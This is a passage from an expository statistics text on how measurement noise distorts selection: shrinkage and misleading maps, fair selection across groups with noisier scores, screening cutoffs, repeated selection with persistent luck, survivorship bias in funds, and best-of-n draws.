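Noise makes raw scores more spread out than the true values, but shrunken estimates are less spread out. If the true values have an SD of τ, the SD is τ/√k for the raw scores and τ√k for the shrunken estimates. Ranking by raw scores therefore puts too many poorly measured members at the extremes, and ranking by shrunken estimates puts too few there.

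Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, analysed this problem in maps of US counties. Manton and colleagues had earlier recommended mapping shrunken cancer rates to stop small counties from dominating the extremes. Gelman and Price accepted that shrunken rates are usually more accurate, but showed that mapping them creates another artefact, in which the most highly coloured areas tend to be places with plenty of data.

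Gelman and Price's main example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Surveyors had measured it in 5,677 homes across 274 counties in the mid-Atlantic states, with 1 to 261 homes per county. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated SD was 1.0 between homes in the same county and 0.7 between county averages. Gelman and Price then imagined counties with these SDs and sample sizes but no geographical pattern, and set each cutoff so that a map would highlight about 10% of counties. Their formulas give the following results for counties with 1 and 100 measured homes.

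| What the map highlights | Share highlighted, 1 home | Share highlighted, 100 homes | Average true level of those highlighted, 1 home | Average true level of those highlighted, 100 homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw averages | 20% | 7% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Highest shrunken estimates | 2% | 13% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Highest marginal z-scores | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

*True levels are in SDs of county averages above the overall mean.*

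The number of homes surveyed in a county doesn't affect the chance that its true level is in the top tenth. But a map of raw averages highlights a county with one measured home almost three times as often as a county with 100, while a map of shrunken estimates highlights it about a fifth as often as the county with 100. Surveyors measured few homes in much of West Virginia, so a map of shrunken estimates would show the state as nearly uniform even if its counties differed greatly.

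The marginal z-score divides a county's distance from the overall mean by the SD that its raw average would have, given its sample size. This gives every county the same chance of being highlighted. Among the highlighted counties, those with few measurements still have lower true levels on average, because a high z-score from a single home is mostly luck. The score is also not an estimate of the radon level, so it is not useful to a householder. Highlighting counties with statistically significantly high averages has a different problem, because a very large sample can make even a trivial excess significant.

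One solution that Gelman and Price discuss is to draw several maps. For each map, a computer picks a random plausible value for every county, given its data, and highlights the highest. A county with no data appears on about a tenth of the maps, and one with many high measurements appears on nearly all of them. If the model is right, sample size does not affect a county's average chance of appearing. But the reader has to compare several maps, because no single map shows which patterns the data support.

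This criticism applies to the overall picture, not to the use of shrinkage for choosing individual counties. An official who has money to treat homes in 27 counties and wants those with the highest expected radon levels should choose the 27 with the highest shrunken estimates. But that list would be a poor guide to where high-radon counties are, because it would miss many with little data.

Similar problems have appeared in later disease maps, many of which are smoothed by shrinking each area's rate toward those of its neighbours. *On prior smoothing with discrete spatial data* (2025) reports that some smoothing models applied to England produced high rates in the north and low rates around London. This pattern was absent from the raw rates, and the paper suggests that heavy smoothing may have created it. *Reliable event rates for disease mapping* (2023) examines preterm births in Pennsylvania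 and finds that a standard model influenced the estimates as much as more than 40 additional preterm births per county would have, even for white mothers, the group with the most data. The model also made the estimates look more precise than the data justified. All of these counties' estimates were classed as reliable under that model, but several were classed as unreliable under a version with less smoothing.

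### Selecting when one group's scores are noisier

In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues compare three rules for filling a fixed number of places when some groups' scores are noisier than others'. The group-blind rule ranks everybody together, and the equal-rate rule selects the same share of each group. The Bayes-optimal rule selects the candidates with the highest shrunken estimates, so the selector has to know how noisy each group's scores are and how the group's true values vary.

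In the opening example, 4.8% of a pool with equal numbers of A and B passes a cutoff of 2.5. The results below assume that the selector fills the same number of places under each rule.

| Rule | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Average true value of all selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.3% | 8.3% | 1.19 |
| Equal-rate | 1.86 | 3.01 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1.51 |
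| Bayes-optimal | 1.55 | 4.03 | 8.3% | 1.3% | 1.62 |

The group-blind rule rejects some people with higher expected true values than people it admits. A member of A who scores just below 2.5 has an expected true value of about 2.0, compared with about 0.8 for a member of B who scores just above it. Replacing the member of B with the member of A raises the expected average, and further exchanges help until the last person admitted from each group has the same expected true value, which makes the rule Bayes-optimal. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, an earlier version of the work, shows that equal-rate cutoffs, measured from the common mean, are proportional to each group's score SD, while Bayes-optimal cutoffs are proportional to its score variance. In this example, B's cutoff is 1.6 times A's under the equal-rate rule and 2.6 times A's under the Bayes-optimal rule.

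Emelianov and colleagues prove that if true values have the same normal distribution in both groups and scores are unbiased, the equal-rate rule selects better people on average than the group-blind rule. This holds at every overall selection rate except one half, where the two rules coincide. Equal rates do better because the average true value rises steadily as the selector moves from the group-blind rates toward the Bayes-optimal ones, and equal rates always lie between the two. The US four-fifths rule is a partial quota that requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other's. Partial quotas like this do at least as well as the group-blind rule but not as well as equal rates.

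A group-blind rule treats two people with the same score alike and does not require anyone to record their group. It may also be the only lawful option, or the only practical one if nobody knows how noisy the scores are. Its drawback is that luck determines who gets many of the places.

An equal-rate rule needs only a ranking within each group, not an estimate of the noise. In the example it achieves about three quarters of the Bayes-optimal rule's improvement. It also cancels a constant bias, because taking five points from everyone in a group does not change their order. If the noisy group makes up less than half the pool, true values are not negative on average, and both groups have the same true-value distribution, then the Bayes-optimal average is at most twice the equal-rate average whenever at most half the candidates get in. In the example it is only 7% higher.

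The Bayes-optimal rule gives the highest expected quality if the selector's figures are right. But it requires a member of B to score 4.03 and a member of A only 1.55, even though the two groups are equally good. The rule disadvantages people whose group the selector measures badly, and an excellent member of B has little chance of proving their quality. Emelianov and colleagues trace this observation to the economist Edmund Phelps, who used it to explain racial differences in wages. They consider the rule a realistic description of employers who know little about a minority and therefore discount favourable evidence about its members.

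The theorem depends on the extra spread being noise. If the spread in the example were entirely real, the group-blind rule would be optimal, and equal selection rates would lower the average true value from 3.26 to 3.04.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* combines real differences in spread with artificial noise in one experiment. It uses the 2009 grades of 384,977 applicants to the Indian Institutes of Technology and treats them as true values. Men's grades had a higher mean than women's (30.8 against 21.2) and a larger SD (51.8 against 39.3). The experiment added noise with an SD of 10 to men's grades and from 10 to 100 to women's. When the women's noise was large and few places were available, selecting men and women at equal rates raised the average true grade of those selected by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar for both sexes, equal rates lowered it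 by about 2%, because more men had very high true grades. Because the noise was invented, the experiment doesn't show which of these conditions holds in Indian admissions.

The result seems less sensitive to the shape of the distribution. In simulations with true values that were uniform, lopsided or heavy-tailed, Emelianov and colleagues found that equal selection rates raised quality by up to 60% over group-blind selection and never lowered it by more than 0.1%. A difference in bias can weaken the result more. If assessors underrate one group more than the other, the group-blind rule may do better over a range of selection rates, because the errors from bias and noise partly offset each other.

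All of this assumes that people's true values stay the same whatever rule the selector uses. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) instead lets candidates choose how much effort to make. More effort produces higher quality on average but is more burdensome. If selection brings a large reward and effort is equally burdensome for everyone, candidates from the noisier group work harder. The accurately measured group then becomes underrepresented, even when the selector uses shrunken estimates. If effort is more burdensome for one group, for instance because its members cannot afford preparatory courses, that group is underrepresented regardless of the noise. Selecting both groups at equal rates can sometimes raise quality above what the unconstrained Bayesian selector achieves, because it changes how hard people work. When rewards are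 small, the earlier results still hold.

### Whether more noise can raise the average

Lu and Smits prove that, for a fixed selection rate, more noise in the selection process never raises the average true value of those selected. Suppose everyone's error grows by the same factor and the cutoff moves to keep the number of places constant. Candidates above a certain true value then become less likely to be selected and those below it more likely, so places pass from better candidates to worse ones. The proof works for any distribution of true values, and even if errors are correlated with them. It also shows that the share of those selected whose true value meets any given standard cannot rise.

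The result applies to scaling up an existing error. Adding a different, independent error can change the shape of the noise, and Lu and Smits note that the economists Lagziel and Lehrer have given examples in which doing so helps.

With a fixed cutoff, noisier scores can raise the average true value of the candidates who pass. Suppose true values have a mean of 100 and an SD of 10, and the cutoff is 85. Without noise, 93.3% of candidates pass, and their true values average 101.4. With independent normal noise with an SD of 10, 85.6% pass, and their true values average 101.9. This average peaks at about 102.0 when the noise SD is about 15.

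Most of the people the noise removes are only slightly above the standard of 85. Someone with a true value of 88 is well below the passers' average, so rejecting them raises that average. The noise also lets in some people from below 85, which lowers the average, but few candidates are below 85. When the cutoff is high, many more candidates are just below it than above it, so noise lets in far more weak candidates. That is why the noisier group's passers were so much worse in the opening example.

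Lu and Smits show that when noise is normal and independent of true value, it can raise the average true value of those who pass only if more than about 79.95% of candidates would pass without it. The cutoff must then be at least 0.84 SDs below the mean. As noise increases, the average rises until the pass rate has dropped to 79.95%, then falls. Such a rise could happen with a driving test or a basic eligibility check, but not with admission to a selective college. If errors are positively correlated with true value, as when examiners overrate strong candidates, some amount of noise raises the average whenever more than half of candidates would pass without it.

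A higher average does not mean that the selection has improved. Lu and Smits measure selection loss by adding up how far each wrongly accepted or rejected person's true value is from the standard. If the standard is 85, wrongly rejecting someone with a true value of 95 adds 10 points to the loss, and wrongly accepting someone with 80 adds 5. This loss never falls as noise increases, because making an error larger can create a new mistake but cannot correct an old one. For every 1,000 candidates in the example, the passers' combined surplus over the standard is about 15,300 points without noise, 14,400 with a noise SD of 10 and 13,600 at the noise level where the average peaks.

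The same effect can mislead someone who compares treatments or programmes by participants' average gain. Suppose patients in two regions would benefit equally from a treatment, and each patient takes it if the benefit they expect exceeds a fixed cost. If most would take it but patients in one region judge their own benefit less accurately, the average gain among treated patients can be larger in that region. Better information there would lead more people to accept the treatment and increase the total benefit after costs, but it would lower the average gain among the treated.

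## When stricter or repeated selection stops raising quality

With normal true values and normal noise, a higher cutoff always selects better members on average. In the earlier example of two equally good groups, raising the cutoff for the badly measured group B from 2.5 to 4 would lift its passers' average true value from 1.0 to 1.4. Many selectors raise the pass mark or add a round of interviews because they expect the same result everywhere. Whether this works depends on the kind of errors the assessment makes and, with several rounds, on whether luck changes between them.

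### A higher bar that lowers the average

Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, describe a journal editor who cannot see the true quality of submitted papers. Of these papers, 10% deserve an A−, 40% a B+, 40% a B− and 10% a C+. Referees grade 80% of papers correctly, 10% two grades too high and 10% two grades too low, regardless of quality. In the table, grades run from 1 (C−) to 9 (A+), so a B+ is 6 and an A− is 7.

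| Lowest grade accepted | Share of papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that deserve an A− | Average true grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| B+ | 49% | 18% | 6.0 |
| A− | 13% | 69% | 6.7 |
| A | 5% | 20% | 6.2 |
| A+ | 1% | 100% | 7.0 |

The average accepted paper deserves close to an A− if the editor accepts the top 13%, but close to a B+ if she accepts only the top 5%. No paper deserves an A, and every error moves a paper by two grades, so the only papers that receive an A are B+ papers that the referees overrated. Raising the bar from A− to A removes the 8% of papers that deserve an A− and received one, and keeps the 4% that deserve a B+ but received an A.

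The editor would do better without a cutoff. If she accepted papers graded A− or A+ and rejected those graded A, everything she published would deserve an A−. Lagziel and Lehrer still see merit in cutoffs because they are simple and transparent, and therefore harder to manipulate. She would also find it hard to explain to authors why she rejected A papers and accepted A− papers.

The reversal can occur without the journal example's artificial errors of exactly two grades. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any distribution of true values with an upper and a lower limit, some unbiased noise (symmetric about zero and independent of true value) makes a stricter cutoff select worse members. The reversal can be almost total, with the lower cutoff selecting nearly the best members possible and the higher one doing no better than a random draw.

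Their proof uses errors that are very rare and large. Suppose the papers' true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the assessor scores 99% of them exactly right. Clerical errors add 100 points to one paper in 200 and subtract 100 points from another one in 200. A cutoff of 95 accepts about 5% of papers, and their true quality averages 93. A cutoff of 100 accepts only the 0.5% of papers that were given the extra points, and their true quality averages 50. At that cutoff, an assessment that is right 99% of the time does no better than picking papers at random.

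Lagziel and Lehrer show that raising the cutoff cannot lower the average true value of the selected items as long as the cutoff stays below the mean true value minus the largest possible error. When the average does fall, it falls by at most the difference between the most positive and most negative errors.

The reversal cannot happen when the noise has the monotone likelihood ratio property, meaning that a higher score always raises the odds of a higher true value relative to a lower one. Normal noise with the same SD for everyone has this property, which is why the reversal never appeared in the earlier examples. The journal's grading lacks it, because the papers graded A are all B+ papers, while those graded A− really are A− papers.

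Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, extends the result to a wide range of signals and to true values with exponential or Pareto (power-law-tailed) distributions, which have no upper limit. Heinsalu builds on a proof by Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy that a lower score can indicate better prospects than a higher one at every standard a selector might set. All of these results show that harmful noise exists, but not how often real assessors produce it. To find out, a selector has to compare the later performance of top scorers with that of people just below them.

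Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss showed in 1981 that a bank can lose money by raising its interest rate, because safe borrowers stop applying. In Lagziel and Lehrer's model, nobody reacts to the cutoff, but a stricter one can still lower quality because of noise alone.

### When an extreme score points to an unreliable source

Rare, large errors also arise when some scores are much noisier than others and the selector does not know which. Suppose skill has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. Each performer's score is skill plus normal noise, and the noise has an SD of 1 for half of the performers and 3 for the other half. For a performer of the first type the reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and for one of the second type it is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If p is the probability that a performer with score x is of the noisy type, shrinkage gives

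expected skill = x · [0.5(1 − p) + 0.1p].

A score of 2.5 is about 1.6 times as likely to come from a noisy performer as from a reliable one, so p is 0.61 and the expected skill is 0.64. A score of 4.5 is about 26 times as likely to come from a noisy performer, so p rises to 0.96 and the expected skill falls to 0.52.

| Score | Probability that the performer is noisy | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
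| 1 | 35% | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 61% | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 96% | 0.52 |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 0.70 |

Expected skill peaks at a score of about 2.6, falls until about 4.5, and then rises by a tenth of a point per point of score. A performer would need to score about 6.4 to have the same expected skill as one who scored 2.6.

In this example, the effect matters more to someone comparing two individuals than to someone accepting everyone above a cutoff. The average skill of those accepted falls only slightly, from 0.61 at a cutoff of 2 to 0.58 at a cutoff of 3.5. It then rises again, because the group above 3.5 includes people with scores of 6 and 7.

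The fall also disappears if the selector knows each performer's noise level. A score of 4.5 then predicts a skill of 2.25 for a reliable performer and 0.45 for a noisy one, and within each type a higher score always predicts more skill.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue more generally that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability and that people should not imitate or praise them on the strength of their results alone. In one of their models, performers go through repeated trials, and each success or failure makes the same result more likely in the next trial. According to Oikofuge's blog post on this research, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, more successes indicate more skill when there is no such feedback. When the feedback is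 strong, the performers with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer, and the performers with the most failures are not the least skilled. Denrell explains on his website that extreme performance is a sign of a strong rich-get-richer process rather than of exceptional skill.

The blog post mainly discusses a 2023 paper in which Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol looked for this pattern in Sweden. They compared men's scores on a cognitive test at military conscription with their earnings around age 40. Average ability rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor (€60,000) a year and then levelled off, with a slight dip among the very highest earners. This fits Denrell and Liu's models, but there are other possible explanations. Keuschnigg and colleagues argue that family connections may open the best-paid jobs to men of moderate ability.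 Employers may also pay more for motivation or social skill, which the test did not measure, in which case the top earners could still be the most able by their employers' standards.

### Repeated rounds with fresh or persistent luck

Suppose a selector tests everyone repeatedly and removes anyone who falls below a cutoff in any round. If luck is independent across rounds, a member's chance of surviving k rounds is the one-round pass rate raised to the power k, and the tail ratio between two groups after k rounds is the one-round ratio raised to the same power. Repetition therefore increases the advantage of whichever group is more likely to pass a single round.

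Suppose a steady type and a variable type both have a mean of 0, with SDs of 1 and 2 respectively. At a cutoff of −1, 84% of the steady type and 69% of the variable type pass each round. After ten rounds, 17.8% of the steady type and 2.5% of the variable type remain, a ratio of about seven to one in favor of the steady type. At a cutoff of +1, 16% of the steady type and 31% of the variable type pass each round. After only three rounds, 0.4% of the steady type and 2.9% of the variable type remain, a ratio of about seven to one in favor of the variable type.

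Lenient cutoffs therefore matter much more under repeated selection. In the earlier example, with SDs of 1 and 1.2, the more variable group passes a cutoff of −1 almost as often as the other group, but after ten rounds it has survived only 59% as often. An employer who dismisses anyone who has one bad year will end up with steady performers, even without meaning to select for steadiness.

If each member's luck is instead fixed for life, everyone who passes the first round gets the same score in every later round and passes again. Ten rounds at a cutoff of −1 therefore leave 84% of the steady type and 69% of the variable type, the same as one round.

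The same difference determines how well survival indicates skill. Suppose half of a population has a skill of 1 and the other half a skill of 0, noise is normal with an SD of 1, and the cutoff is 0. About 84% of the skilled and 50% of the unskilled pass one round, so 63% of the survivors are skilled. After five rounds with fresh luck, 93% are. With persistent luck the share stays at 63%, because everyone who passes the first round also passes the other four.

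### When the cutoff rises with the survivors

In many contests, firms and managers have to beat whoever is left, so the standard for survival rises as each round removes the weakest. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulate such an industry in *When More Selection Is Worse*, with 50 firms that are each equally likely to have a skill of 1 or 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus luck. In every period, the worst 10% of firms leave and are replaced by new firms, half of them skilled on average.

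Denrell and colleagues ran four versions, 10,000 times each. Luck followed either a normal distribution or the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and it either stayed the same throughout a firm's life or changed every period. In three of the versions, the share of skilled firms rose over time. In the version with persistent, heavy-tailed luck, the share rose at first, then fell, and ended close to its starting value of 50%. In that version, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

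If luck persists across rounds, candidates survive them all by performing above the latest cutoff, which is the highest, so the share of survivors who are skilled can be calculated from the tail probabilities at that cutoff. The table shows this share for three distributions of luck in a group that starts out half skilled and receives no new entrants. The tails of the Laplace distribution used here shrink by a factor of e with each point.

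| Performance required to survive | Normal luck | Laplace luck | Cauchy luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 62% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

If each round removes a tenth of the survivors, the Cauchy column peaks after about nine rounds and falls to 53% after about 32. An unskilled firm needs one more point of luck than a skilled firm to reach the same performance. Under a normal distribution, that extra point gets harder to come by as the cutoff rises, but far out in a Cauchy tail it makes little difference, because most firms with luck above 9 also have luck above 10.

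Denrell and colleagues express this through the hazard function, the density at a point divided by the tail probability beyond it. It measures the rate at which surviving firms fail as the cutoff rises. A skilled firm needs luck of at least c − 1 to pass a cutoff of c, and an unskilled firm needs at least c, so the comparison is between the hazards at c − 1 and c. The hazard rises for normal luck, so a higher cutoff removes a larger share of the unskilled firms. Moving it from 2 to 2.1 removes about 14% of the remaining skilled firms and 21% of the unskilled ones. The hazard eventually falls for Cauchy luck, so moving the cutoff from 10 to 10.1 removes slightly more of the skilled firms (1.1%) than of the unskilled ones (1.0%).

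The unlucky unskilled firms left the industry long ago, and the unskilled firms that remain have very high performance. Some firms with mediocre luck survived the early rounds because they were skilled, but they are now just above the cutoff, and later rounds remove them.

The first round of selection raises the share of skilled firms whatever the distribution of luck. With persistent luck, the share eventually returns to its starting point if and only if luck is long-tailed. A distribution is long-tailed if, for any fixed distance y, the chance of exceeding c + y divided by the chance of exceeding c approaches 1 as c grows. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are examples. The result also holds for long-tailed distributions that, unlike the Cauchy, have a finite variance. With a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, the share peaks at about 74% and is down to 58%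 at a cutoff of 10, which only about one firm in 800 exceeds.

If luck changes every period, the share of skilled firms rises in every round for any continuous distribution, even a Cauchy. Passing a late round, with its extreme cutoff, reveals little about a firm's skill, but the firm also had to pass the early, moderate rounds, which were separate tests.

Real luck usually persists in part from one period to the next. In another set of simulations, the worst 35% of firms leave each period, and a firm carries over a fraction of its last performance before new Cauchy-distributed luck is added. The share of skilled firms eventually declines when that fraction is 0.9 but rises to a plateau when it is 0.8. The decline also occurs when entrants copy the skill of survivors 90% of the time, though not when they always do so. In a version where no firm leaves but strong performers grow by 10% a period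 and weak ones shrink by 10%, average skill, weighted by firm size, rises and then falls.

Two other assumptions matter as much as the distribution of luck. The cutoff has to keep rising, since under a fixed cutoff the skilled share never falls. Skill also must not produce extreme results itself. When both skill and luck had heavy tails in the simulations, average skill kept rising. Denrell and colleagues compare sprinting with trading. A runner who averages 15 seconds over 100 metres will never finish in under 10 by luck, so an extreme time proves ability, whereas a trader with no special ability can have a spectacular year through luck.

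Average performance rises with every round of selection, even while average skill is falling. An investor who expects a firm's luck to last, for instance because millions of customers already depend on its product, may be right to prefer the oldest survivors. A manager who wants to learn from successful firms should study those that survived a moderate number of rounds, because the manager can copy their skill but not their luck.

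Denrell and colleagues do not test the decline on data from a real industry, and one of their applications looks doubtful. They suggest that repeated selection on growth makes the share of productive firms level off, because growth rates follow a Laplace distribution. But they also report that growth rates are barely correlated from one year to the next. This is closer to the case where luck changes every period, and in that case the share would keep rising. Their academic example is more plausible. Citations are heavy-tailed and accumulate over a career, and early recognition attracts more of them, so committees that repeatedly promote the most cited researchers could end up with a less able group than they had after the first few rounds.

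### Adding a stage to a screening process

*Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) shows that adding a second stage can make the outcome worse, even when each stage has fresh noise. Fresh noise guaranteed improvement in the industry model, but here the final number of places is fixed. An employer who wants to hire 5% of applicants and adds a second interview therefore has to let more than 5% through the first one.

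Their example is a preventive treatment for people at high risk of infection, with enough doses for 5% of the population. True risk is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a simple test measures it with an error of up to 25 points either way, with all errors in that range equally likely. The government can treat the 5% with the highest scores, or it can give the top 10% a second test, whose error is at most 20 points, and treat the half who score higher on it. The average true risk is 92.5 for those treated after one test and 92.2 for those treated after two. The government has therefore paid for a second, more accurate test and treated people who are, on average, slightly less suitable.

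If there are only enough supplies for 3% of people, and 6% take the second test, the single test is better in a stronger sense. For any level of risk, treating people after one test reaches at least as many people above that level as treating them after two. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that this happens for any pair of distributions once places are scarce enough, provided that true values and errors both have limits and each stage rejects a meaningful share. When most people get a place, the second stage improves the selection.

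With enough stages, the outcome approaches that of a perfect test, even if no test is better than the first. The table shows the results of repeating the first test with new errors and the same cutoff each time, where 5% always remain at the end.

| Number of rounds | Cutoff in each round | Average true value of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.6 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 92.0 |
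| 4 | 81.5 | 92.7 |
| 10 | 74.5 | 95.8 |
| 50 | 71.0 | 97.4 |
| Perfect test | 95.0 | 97.5 |

The second round lowers the average by almost a point, and the average doesn't exceed its one-round level until the fourth round. With 50 rounds, each round rejects few people. A person with a true value above 96 can never fail, because even the worst error leaves them above the cutoff of 71. Someone with a true value of 80 has a substantial chance of failing each round and eventually fails.

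Requiring two referees to approve a paper is equivalent to selecting in two stages, so a journal that requires unanimity can have this problem even if both referees review the paper at the same time.

The second test does harm in Lagziel and Lehrer's model because the selector ignores how far each person passed the first. Someone who passed by 20 points has no advantage in the second stage over someone who barely passed. A selector who kept both scores could do at least as well as with one test by ignoring the second. If the government in the table gave everyone two tests and treated the 5% with the highest average score, the true risk of those treated would average 93.4, compared with 92.5 for one test and 91.6 for two separate cutoffs.

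The limits on true values also matter. Suppose instead that true values and noise are both normal with an SD of 1, and the selector accepts 1% of candidates. With one test, the true values of those selected average 1.9. Requiring candidates to pass two tests, with the same cutoff on each, raises the average to 2.1, although the cutoffs must be lower for 1% to pass. The warning therefore applies best when many candidates are close to a ceiling, and is weaker when exceptional candidates are far better than the rest.

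### Surviving investment funds

Investment funds go through repeated selection because managers close or merge funds that do badly. A database of surviving funds only leaves out these failures. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992), Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross showed that this omission, combined with differences in volatility between funds, can make past performance seem to predict future performance.

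The two types from the section on repeated rounds could be investment funds whose managers have no skill, so every fund's return equals the market's on average. The yearly SD around the market return is 5 percentage points for calm funds and 10 for volatile funds. Returns are independent from year to year, and a fund closes if it trails the market by more than 5 points in any year. Of 1,000 funds of each type, about 178 calm funds and 25 volatile funds are still open after ten years.

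The calm survivors beat the market by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year, and the volatile survivors by 5.1. An investor who saw only the survivors would conclude that risky funds earn more and that their managers have proved their skill over a decade. In the eleventh year, both types again match the market on average.

The survivors also seem to show persistent skill. Among funds that stay open for two years, those that beat the market by more than 5 points in the first year beat it by 3.7 points on average in the second, and the rest beat it by 2.6. Volatile funds are more common among the first-year winners, and volatile funds that avoid closure have higher average returns. If the researcher adds the second-year results of the funds that closed then, both averages drop to zero.

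This pattern depends on funds having different volatilities and being judged on each year separately. Suppose instead that all funds have an SD of 5 points and that a fund closes if its total over two years is more than 5 points behind the market. A fund that trailed by 5 points in the first year survives only if it at least matches the market in the second, so the survivors among these funds beat the market by an average of 4.0 points in year two. Surviving funds that led by 5 points in the first year lead by an average of only 0.3 points in the second. Losers therefore appear to recover and winners appear to fade, although again no fund has any skill. A researcher can avoid both errors by following every fund from the date an investor could have chosen it and keeping its results through the year it closed.

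## The best of n draws, independent and correlated

How quickly the standard in best-of-n selection rises with n depends on the shape of the distribution and on whether the draws are correlated.

### The distribution of the maximum

The best of n draws is at most x only if every draw is at most x. If the draws are independent and each has probability F(x) of being at most x, the probability that the best is at most x is F(x)ⁿ. In the first group of the opening case (mean 100, SD 10), 97.7% of applicants score 120 or less, so the probability that the best of 100 such applicants scores 120 or less is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

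The median of the best of n draws is the score x at which F(x)ⁿ equals one half. A single draw exceeds this score with a probability of about 0.69/n. For normal scores, the median is 1.50 SDs above the mean when n is 10, 2.46 when n is 100 and 3.20 when n is 1,000. Keeping the best of n therefore works like a cutoff that rises with n, although the winning score varies from one set of draws to the next.

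The expected value of the best of n normal draws is

μ + σ·c(n),

where c(n) depends only on the number of draws. The table gives c(n), a common approximation to it, and the expected best for two groups from an earlier example.

| Draws | c(n) | √(2 ln n) | Expected best, mean 100 and SD 10 | Expected best, mean 97 and SD 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 97 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 115.4 | 115.5 |
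| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 125.1 | 127.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 132.4 | 135.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 148.6 | 155.4 |

The approximation comes from finding the score z that one draw in n exceeds. The main factor in the normal tail probability is exp(−z²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n). The result is too high because it ignores the division by z√(2π), but it shows why the expected best grows so slowly with n. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds 0.97 SDs, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

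The mean adds the same amount to the expected best at every n, while c(n) multiplies the SD. A more variable group B with a lower mean therefore has the higher expected best when c(n) exceeds (μA − μB)/(σB − σA), the same ratio that located the crossing cutoff. In the table this ratio is 3/2 = 1.5, and c(n) first exceeds it at ten draws. If B's SD were 10.5, the ratio would be 6, and the selector would need more than 500 million draws.

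### Tail shape

These figures depend on the normal tail. The next table shows the expected best draw for four distributions, in SDs above the mean. The uniform distribution is spread evenly between two limits, and the power law is the one from the section on heavy tails, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x.

| Draws | Uniform | Normal | Laplace | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
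| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 3.18 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 4.80 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 6.43 | 32.0 |

The shape of the distribution has little effect on the expected best of ten draws but a large effect on the expected best of 1,000. The uniform distribution ends 1.73 SDs above its mean, so a selector gains almost nothing from drawing more than a hundred times. For the Laplace distribution, each tenfold increase in draws eventually adds a constant amount to the expected best, about 1.6 SDs. For the power law, each tenfold increase more than doubles the expected best, and the first more than triples it.

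The expected best of ten draws is 3.1 from a normal pool with an SD of 2, but 1.7 from this power-law pool with an SD of 1. With 100 draws, the power-law pool is ahead, 5.5 to 5.0. A limit on scores can also prevent extra spread from ever making up for a lower mean. With normal scores, the pool with the larger SD always has the higher expected best once there are enough draws, but with uniform scores it never does if the ratio above exceeds 1.73.

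### Draws with a shared component

Draws often have something in common, as the ten loaves from one batch of dough did. A simple model writes each draw as

Xᵢ = μ + σ(√ρ·S + √(1 − ρ)·Eᵢ),

where S is the same for all draws, Eᵢ is separate for each, and all of these terms are independent and normal with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. Each draw still has mean μ and SD σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ.

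The shared term raises or lowers all n draws together, so it has no influence on which of them is best, and on average it contributes nothing. Only the separate terms benefit from selection. The expected best is therefore

μ + σ√(1 − ρ)·c(n).

The loaves had a total SD of 10 and a within-batch correlation of 0.36, so the best of ten loaves is on average 12.3 points above the bakery's mean if they come from one batch and 15.4 points above it if they come from ten different batches.

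With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 100 draws falls from 2.51 to 1.77 SDs, about the same as for 16 independent draws. With a correlation of 0.9, even 1,000 draws only match about four independent ones. If an independent draw takes less than six times the resources of one correlated at 0.5, then 16 independent draws give about the same expected best as 100 correlated ones and use fewer resources.

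This equivalence holds only for the average. The shared term makes the best of the 100 correlated draws more variable, with an SD of 0.77 compared with 0.54 for the best of 16 independent draws. The correlated set is therefore more likely to produce a draw above 3 SDs (5.6% compared with 2.1%), but also more likely to produce nothing good.

### Expected passers, the chance of any, and clusters

Correlation makes extreme results rarer in only one sense. The table shows the results for 100 draws with a fixed cutoff three SDs above the mean.

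| Correlation | Expected number above the cutoff | Chance of at least one | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 12.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 5.6% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.135 | 1.1% | 13 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.135% | 100 |

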